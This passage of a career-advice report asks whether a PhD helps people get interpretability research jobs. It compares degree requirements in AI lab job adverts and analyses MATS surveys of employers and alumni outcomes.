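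The DeepMind team's change probably leaves complete reverse engineering somewhat more dependent on universities, especially since Anthropic's team has also moved in a similar direction. This is an inference from a few teams' announcements, as nobody has counted who works on what. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggested in 2024 that the alignment community might turn away from the field while others continued working in it.

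Some companies have stayed with the older goal. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes models trained to be easier to trace. Leo Gao of OpenAI then defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), though he stressed that he was speaking for himself. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* sets out to understand how representations form in models. Universities may not pursue the older goal, because the DeepMind team encouraged academics to follow its example.

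A PhD has become a more attractive place to reverse-engineer whole models. But if fewer companies pursue that goal, graduates may find fewer jobs where they can continue the work.

### Where the degree itself counts

Professors need a PhD, and Chughtai expects government agencies to care more about degrees than small start-ups do, because large organisations often can't judge technical ability. In *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, the former PhD student in Germany adds that a doctorate can bring credibility in AI governance and help people rise in some organisations. These are two people's impressions, so it is worth checking the requirements for any particular government post.

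Some people care more about which country they study in than about the degree. A commenter on Chughtai's post wrote that studying in the United States is one of the easiest ways to get long-term permission to work there, and that a funded PhD is far cheaper than almost any alternative. Immigration rules may have changed since that comment in late 2024, so applicants should check them before committing several years to a PhD for this reason.

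## What hiring practice, careers and programme surveys show

### What job advertisements ask for

Most employers of interpretability researchers will consider someone without a PhD, but they want experience instead, often several years of it. For engineers, this is mostly experience building software. Anthropic wanted 5 to 10 or more years of it in *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, a job advert online in January 2026. Goodfire has asked research engineers for at least five years in machine learning infrastructure, research engineering or systems programming. Transluce sets no minimum in its advert *Research Engineer* (June 2026), but wants people who have fine-tuned language models, designed new architectures and created evaluations.

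Research scientists need a research record. For its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* post, also advertised in January 2026, Anthropic looked for a strong research record "in any field" and some work on interpretability. That wording suits physicists and biologists, many of whom will have built their record during a PhD. Google's *Research Scientist, Mechanistic Interpretability, Special Projects* post was in a group outside Google DeepMind. Applicants had to have submitted at least one paper, and Google preferred people with a year's experience of starting and managing research agendas. Goodfire required at least two years of relevant experience for its *Research Scientist* post, and OpenAI listed two years of research engineering in its March advertisement. Someone whose only experience was a three-month programme would not meet several of these criteria, although none of the four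 employers insisted on a doctorate.

The strictest wording came from a Google DeepMind team other than Nanda's. Its job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Interpretability of LLMs* (2025), lists a PhD in machine learning, statistics or a related field, along with a strong publication record. When Google DeepMind announced openings on Nanda's team that year, it named no degree and described the ideal candidate as someone with machine learning engineering experience and some hands-on interpretability research. Requirements can differ between teams at the same company, so applicants may want to check each team's.

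Chughtai expected government agencies to care more about degrees than small start-ups do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is an exception, at least in its stated requirements. It advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* to join a team that studies whether tests and monitoring of AI models remain reliable, partly by using interpretability. Applicants needed a record of relevant work, which could include blog posts, and AISI counted training through MATS or a similar programme in their favour.

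On degrees, the advertisements compare as follows:

| Employer and job | Date | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research scientist | January 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent experience |
| Anthropic, research engineer | January 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent experience |
| Google DeepMind, Nanda's team | First half of 2025 | None named |
| Google DeepMind, another team's research scientist | 2025 | PhD |
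| Google, research scientist | May 2026 | PhD or equivalent practical experience |
| OpenAI, researcher | March 2026 | PhD or research experience |
| Goodfire, research scientist | April 2026 | PhD or equivalent experience |
| Goodfire, research engineer | Undated | None named |
| Transluce, research engineer | June 2026 | None named |
| UK AISI, scientist or engineer | Closed 7 June 2026 | None named |

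These are only stated requirements. An employer that accepts equivalent experience in principle may still hire mostly people with doctorates. Other employers are more flexible than their listed criteria suggest, and both Anthropic and AISI encourage people to apply even if they don't meet every one.

Advertisements also go out of date. OpenAI's careers site now lists a *Researcher, Alignment Interpretability* role, whose requirements may differ from those advertised in March. Anthropic's two advertisements predate its team's move away from fully decomposing models, but the education requirement has barely changed. By mid-2026, Anthropic required applicants for full-time jobs to have a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience.

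Anthropic offered between $315,000 and $560,000 a year for both jobs, so someone who turned down such an offer to do a five-year PhD could give up almost $1.6 million in salary before tax, even at the bottom of the range. Very few people deciding whether to start a PhD have an offer like that. AISI expected to pay most successful applicants between £85,000 and £95,000.

### What employers say they look for

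In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Technical organisations said they had too few senior people to supervise juniors. Some had the money for another junior researcher but nobody with time to manage one, so they hired only people who needed very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who could set their own agenda.

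A doctorate alone doesn't convince these employers that someone has this skill, although Gleave recommends a PhD for learning it. They put most trust in having worked with the person, or in a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. MATS reports that they find this far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little because, in one interviewee's words, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

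A PhD student with a supervisor whom the labs know and trust is therefore in a much better position than one with an equally good supervisor whom they don't. Students without such a supervisor can partly make up for it by working with someone at a lab during the degree. Some employers said the three-month MATS project was often too short to tell whether a fellow was independent or had done well only under close supervision.

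Employers at the time mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. If they are right, the skill that Gleave wants PhDs to teach will become more valuable, and the entry-level jobs that Nanda's route relies on will become harder to find. But a student who starts in autumn 2027 will graduate between about 2030 and 2033, when employers may want something else. A reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, and was told that MATS hadn't formally checked.

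The interviews cover AI safety as a whole, including some governance jobs, and MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions. MATS also chose which organisations to interview. It runs a programme that supplies them with staff, so it has an interest in the conclusion that fellowships matter for hiring. However, the report also includes employers' criticism of three-month projects, which is unfavourable to MATS.

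Nanda's account is more specific to interpretability. He told 80,000 Hours that frontier labs look mainly for proven research ability and engineering skill, and that they value research more if it is relevant to frontier language models. His own team often rejects people for weak engineering, though he thinks a fantastic researcher can make up for it. He also recommends getting to know lab researchers whose work one admires, by writing to them or meeting them at conferences. This fits what the MATS interviewees said about trust.

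The announcement for his team shows why engineering matters so much. Google DeepMind expected the new hire to spend about half their time on new research and half implementing existing methods, sometimes with tedious engineering. It warned that the job would offer much less autonomy than a typical PhD and probably wouldn't suit someone who strongly valued autonomy and had unusual research ideas. Someone who chooses a PhD for the freedom might not want this job afterwards.

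### Careers with and without a doctorate

Neither Nanda nor Chris Olah, whom Anthropic names as its interpretability research lead, has a graduate degree. Both have led teams at frontier labs, so a doctorate can't be strictly necessary even to lead a team. Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, who work on interpretability at Anthropic, have doctorates. The same team has hired a former astronomer.

Other people, like Josh Engels, were partway through a PhD when they took a job. One former MATS fellow told MATS in 2024 that they were about to pause a PhD to join an alignment team at Anthropic. These careers support Nanda's claim that students needn't always finish, but not the broader claim that a PhD is unnecessary. Engels had already done interpretability research as a doctoral student, and that work may well be why Nanda wanted to hire him.

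An applicant can't judge their chances from successful people's careers, because nobody sees how many others tried the same route. In an invented example, a team hires 10 of 1,000 applicants without a PhD and 5 of 50 applicants with one. A list of the new members would look encouraging to people without a PhD, because it would include twice as many people without the degree as with it. Yet applicants without a PhD had a 1% chance of a job, compared with 10% for those with one.

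Even the real acceptance rates wouldn't settle the matter, since good PhD programmes choose strong applicants to begin with.

The evidence on Nanda's former mentees is a little more informative because it includes a rough total. In September 2025 his interviewer at 80,000 Hours said that Nanda had mentored about 50 people and thought that seven of them were working at frontier AI companies. Several others had gone into government or regulation. The seven are about 14% of a carefully selected group. That figure doesn't distinguish between people with and without doctorates, and some of the 50 may have still been doing a PhD or not wanted to join a lab. Even so, it suggests that a place with a famous mentor comes nowhere near guaranteeing a frontier lab job.

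### Where MATS fellows end up

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of these alumni, 72 (46%) replied. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40% and a PhD for 20%. At the time, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

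Four-fifths of the respondents had no PhD, and 78% were doing alignment work, but MATS didn't report the outcomes by degree. Respondents with a PhD could have had most of the jobs while those without one did most of the independent research, or the reverse.

Some respondents had also struggled with independent research. One called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another had found living on short-term grants too stressful. Since MATS, just over half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

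The missing replies leave a lot of room for error. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni in total, and about 56 of the 72 respondents were doing alignment work. If none of the other 85 alumni were, the true share would be

56/157 ≈ 36%

If all of them were, it would be

(56 + 85)/157 ≈ 90%

Neither extreme is likely, but people still in the field probably have more reason to answer a survey from MATS, so 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

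A smaller follow-up had less encouraging results. MATS heard from 18 of the 36 fellows who stayed on for its spring 2024 extension, about five months after it ended in July. Of those 18, six (33%) were doing independent research, four (22%) were pursuing a PhD and three (17%) had no work.

Most fellows in the extension had hoped to join a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded, although one person had joined a lab in a technical job outside safety. At least two had started or continued a PhD, which was their first choice, and MATS noted that moving into academia seemed more achievable in some cases. The former PhD student in Germany had the same impression. However, the outcomes of 18 people who finished in 2024 are weak evidence about the prospects of someone who finishes in 2027.

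In a separate survey at the end of the extension, at least 60% of the 16 fellows who responded had doubts about whether they were technically ready. One concern was that top labs wanted three to five years of experience in software or machine learning engineering. A PhD wouldn't necessarily have given them that experience, and some of the fellows were unsure whether to do one.

MATS now advertises that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, which is higher than that follow-up might suggest. It gives no method or response rate beside the figure, and the category could include PhD students and independent researchers as well as people with jobs. The 78% figure in the 2024 survey covers a different group and uses a different definition, so the small drop doesn't show that outcomes have become worse.

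None of these results covers interpretability alone. They also don't compare people who did a PhD with people who chose MATS instead, because many fellows do both. One respondent to the 2024 survey was a first-year graduate student at Oxford who was continuing research from MATS. Another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. If either of them later joins a lab, MATS and their graduate study could both have contributed.

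MATS selects its fellows carefully, so researchers would need to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place to measure the programme's effect. To find out whether a PhD helps, they would ideally compare people who had both a PhD offer and a good job offer, some of whom chose the PhD and some the job. Even then, the two groups might have wanted different careers from the start.

The closest evidence to a comparison by degree comes from MATS, which found that education was not a consistently strong predictor of mentors' ratings. This is mildly encouraging for people without a PhD who have already been admitted to the programme. But the ratings cover a few months of supervised work, and the main argument for a PhD concerns what people can do unsupervised several years later.
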